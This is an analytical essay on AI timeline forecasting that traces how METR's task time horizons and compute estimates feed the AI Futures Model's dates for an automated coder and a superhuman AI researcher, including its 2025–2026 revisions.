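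Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes when METR published the method. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Ryan Greenblatt later gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was possible if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

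In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days (METR, 2026). For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. Extrapolations of the trend therefore depend on which years they use, and reasoning models were available for most of the recent years.

Some of the speed-up around 2024 may come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons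 double every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes implies a horizon of about 15 minutes a year earlier, so the best models were probably passing through this easier range just as reasoning models appeared.

That can't explain the growth in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The horizon doubled two and a half times in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, or once every three and a half months, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

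The measurements have since become much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every seven months, that interval covers more than two years of progress. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only estimated how long a person would take. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents the growing difficulty of measurement as a main finding.

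### A simple conversion into compute

A rough regression comparing METR's 50% horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be used to convert task length into a compute requirement. Ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long. On the fitted line, 1e31 FLOP corresponds to a task of about two and a half months, and 1e35 FLOP to a task of a hundred years. Interpolating gives about 1e32 FLOP for a one-year task and 5e32 FLOP for a three-year task.

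Those figures are close to Crox's 2e32, but they deserve little weight. Epoch AI had no accurate compute figures for the recent reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose horizons were growing fastest. For this reason, the regression's author later stopped considering the data relevant.

The slope is also uncertain. A fit to only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is tighter, but each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to only a 3.2-fold increase in task length. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) would require 4.8 orders of magnitude more compute at the steeper slope and 6.5 at this shallower one, a difference of about 50 times.

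Algorithms were also improving, and the regression counts their contribution as an effect of compute. If physical compute grew fourfold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a tenfold increase in physical compute took 1.7 years, during which algorithms became about six times as efficient. The fivefold gain in task length then came from about 60 times as much effective compute, which is only a 2.4-fold gain for each tenfold increase. A forecaster who used the original slope in a model of effective compute would therefore set the requirement far too low.

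### How the AI Futures Model sets the requirement

METR extrapolates the trend in calendar time, which works only while the inputs to AI progress keep growing at the usual rate. If developers run short of chips or money, horizons will grow more slowly each year, even if a given increase in effective compute lengthens them as much as before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) therefore treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, which it forecasts separately.

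The conversion depends on the horizon's current doubling time. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and horizons double every seven months, each doubling takes about 4.3 times as much effective compute. If horizons double every four months, each doubling takes about 2.3 times as much. A faster trend therefore lowers the requirement, unless the forecaster also raises the growth rate of effective compute.

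The forecaster then has to choose the horizon an automated coder needs. The coder must be as productive without human programmers as the project's present programmers would be without AI, and it can use up to 5% of the project's compute. The model uses 80% horizons, and Kokotajlo's first median for the requirement was three years. He was far from sure of it, and asked whether a month might be enough or it would take a hundred years.

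The third choice is the shape of the curve. The group argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of effective compute. It therefore assumes that each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. As an example with invented numbers, if the next doubling takes half an order of magnitude and each one after it takes 10% less, twelve doublings take 3.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 6 if every doubling took the same amount. The total never exceeds 5, however many doublings there are.

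The assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially matters as much as anything METR has measured. If they grow exponentially instead, and Kokotajlo's other parameters stay the same, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moves from 2029 to 2034. The assumption also makes the requirement hard to check, because the two curves look alike until the horizon is already long.

With an automated coder, people still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. The model's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also matches the best human researcher in research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's overall median forecasts were 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher, each a year later than the model's median.

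### Why the date moved by five years

The group compares its old and new models using an older milestone, the superhuman coder. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the automated coder because it requires an AI that can do the work of a staff in which every programmer is as good as the best one, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.

With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped build both models, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, or September 2028 with plain exponential growth. The December model gave December 2031. The group breaks down the difference of about five years from the January 2027 date like this:

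| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | about 1 year |

None of these is an adjustment for the arrival of reasoning models. New evidence about those models affects the date only through the updated parameters, and it made the date later. The 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years of the delay. The comparison used only 80% horizons, so it left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% result.

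The largest change corrects two errors in the old model. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted, which ignored that new improvements become harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before full automation. The group attributes about half of this overestimate to a bug and the rest to an interpolation that now looks too optimistic.

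Three of the four items concern how quickly software improves or inputs grow. Only the updated parameters directly concern how much effective compute the automated coder needs, and they contribute about a year.

The forecasters' own views changed less than the model's dates did. The year in the scenario's title was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They have since added this to the *AI 2027* page. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, and in December 2025 his median for an automated coder was mid-2032. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, January 2026) responded to news articles that had misunderstood the change.

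### Two readings of the faster trend

Kokotajlo gave two explanations for why horizons were growing faster from 2024. One was that the accelerating curve had begun to bend upward, as the theory predicts it will a year or two before horizons become infinite. The other was that developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning.

He leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation for the fast growth, because other benchmarks sped up at about the same time and he had no theoretical reason to expect those to accelerate without limit. He also expected the fast growth to end once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, as Josh You and Crox had predicted. He still considered an upward bend "plausible (though not likely)".

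The choice affects the date by several years. With a plain exponential, the model's standard parameters gave Kokotajlo a date of 2034. Using the doubling time of about four months from the reinforcement learning era gave 2030. But if he was right that the fast growth was temporary, the four-month rate should not last until 2030. Kokotajlo also doubted that he could change the curve and keep everything else fixed, because an exponential implies a different interpretation of long horizons.

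Reasoning models could therefore bring the date forward without changing the requirement. A temporary burst of reinforcement learning that produces one extra doubling of the horizon leaves one fewer doubling to go, while a permanent improvement would reduce the effective compute needed for every remaining doubling. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is closer to the temporary burst, which gives little reason to lower the requirement for the remaining doublings.

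### Is longer thinking counted as training?

Davidson's model and GATE have separate terms for thinking time, but the AI Futures Model converts effective training compute directly into a time horizon. METR's measurement of that horizon does not distinguish gains from better training from gains from longer thinking. The model's relationship between training compute and task length therefore includes gains from longer thinking.

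This doesn't make the forecast date wrong if thinking time keeps growing as it has, but if that growth stops, the date will be too early. Suppose horizons double every four months and half the gain, measured in logarithms, comes from longer thinking, which is the share Ho and Berg found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If thinking time then stayed constant, horizons would double every eight months. An 80% horizon of half an hour must double 12 times to reach a working year, which would take eight years instead of four.

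Eight months is slower than the trend before reasoning models, so half is probably too large a share for the whole period, unless ordinary training has become less productive. Lifland has said he would assume a slower trend if he thought most of the gains came from inference scaling (using more compute to run the models). That would correct the forecast, but it depends on his judgement of where the gains came from, because the model has no separate term for inference scaling.

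The limit of 5% of the project's compute also excludes a model that could replace programmers only by using an enormous amount of compute. o3's results on the ARC puzzles at its higher setting were roughly comparable, because they also took an enormous amount of compute.

With Aschenbrenner's estimate for the chips of 2027 and AISI's token counts, the 5% of compute that the definition allows would replace about 50,000 programmers. Replacing 500 would leave enough compute for each automated programmer to think 100 times as long. On these figures, a laboratory could rely heavily on thinking time and still satisfy the definition, and the model would record the result as a gain from effective training compute.

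### The April 2026 revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new models continued the fast trend in the first months of 2026, although Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

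Both changes lower the requirement in effective compute. A simple exponential calculation shows roughly how much, assuming that the 80% horizon starts at half an hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and effective compute grows 12-fold a year. These are the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
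| Three working years | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| One working year | 5.9 | 4.3 |

Kokotajlo's changes reduce the distance from 6.7 orders of magnitude to 4.3, or about 250-fold, mostly because of the shorter doubling time. The full model would give smaller distances, because each doubling in it takes less effective compute than the one before. Still, the group had lowered its requirement in response to models that used reasoning training, but it presented this as a faster trend in horizons and did not publish the change in FLOP.

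The same evidence could instead mean that reasoning training made effective compute grow faster, in which case each doubling of the horizon may take as much of it as before. Both interpretations give the same date while growth continues. The dates differ if growth in physical compute slows, because a lower requirement is permanent, whereas faster growth in effective compute may depend on developers continuing to scale up reinforcement learning.

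The group reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI companies' revenue and the popularity of coding agents also influenced their forecasts. A comparison of actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario pointed to similar dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

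### August: other ways to set the requirement

By August 2026 AI Futures Project had become less comfortable with time horizons. Nobody could say with much confidence which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required.

One extrapolation uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months until total uplift reached 20. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which counted from August 2026 gives a date of about May 2028.

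The current uplift and its growth are both uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the typical figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the part above 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

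The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. The group concedes that the guesses may still have been biased towards dates its members already expected.

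The switch to coding uplift makes the treatment of thinking time a little more realistic, because uplift measures AI as people use it at work, where waiting and cost matter. It still doesn't separate the contributions of training and thinking time. The group wrote that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Partly for that reason, the model's website now shows the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute. The conversion assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, and the group sets that number so that the index currently rises 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold increase adds about 14 points. It would add only about seven at the pace of about eight points a year that Epoch AI measured before the acceleration. As with the four-month doubling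 time, the faster progress of the reasoning era makes each tenfold increase count for more, which reduces how much more effective compute the model requires for an automated coder.

The overall forecasts became only slightly earlier in August. Kokotajlo took the model's date for the automated coder and moved it one month earlier. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also noted that the projections of compute and staff had not changed since December, although he now expected more spending on data centres.

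### November: a faster date without a new requirement

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

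Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

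They used several simple extrapolations and one version of the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Recent growth in staff's reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
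| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing parameter ranges and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, rather than choosing a new requirement. A larger share of the remaining simulations presumably have low requirements, but some may match because AI helps research more at a given level of effective compute. The remaining simulations are also a small and unusual subset of the model's original range. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates became later.

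They could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong, so the November revision does not support any particular change in the compute requirement, although it did change the estimated pace of progress and the date.

Their main source is also hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

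In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is simply the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that the Epoch index roughly doubled its pace in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also about doubled. If AI assistance were a second cause alongside reasoning training, one might expect a laboratory to speed up twice, to about four times its original rate.

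If so, Lifland and colleagues have mistaken a delayed gain from reinforcement learning for AI automating its own research, and progress could slow again as the scale-up ends. Public scores can't show which explanation is right because the data for a single company are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. METR saw internal evidence and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but its 80% figure was only a guess.

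Growth in compute for experiments may also have driven the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later came to think this growth was a likely driver. METR had already concluded that faster growth in *training* compute was not a big part of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a requirement stated only in training compute leaves out one of the main inputs to progress, and extrapolating the recent pace assumes that Anthropic can keep adding chips for experiments as quickly as it has.

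Data from inside AI companies also raise doubts about the horizons themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

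A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. This does not necessarily delay the forecast date by 20 months, because Kokotajlo may have chosen a one-year horizon partly to allow for real projects being messier than METR's tasks, in which case the requirement already includes some of the gap. Slower growth in real work is a bigger problem for the method, because the requirement depends on how much each increase in effective compute lengthens the tasks that AI can do.
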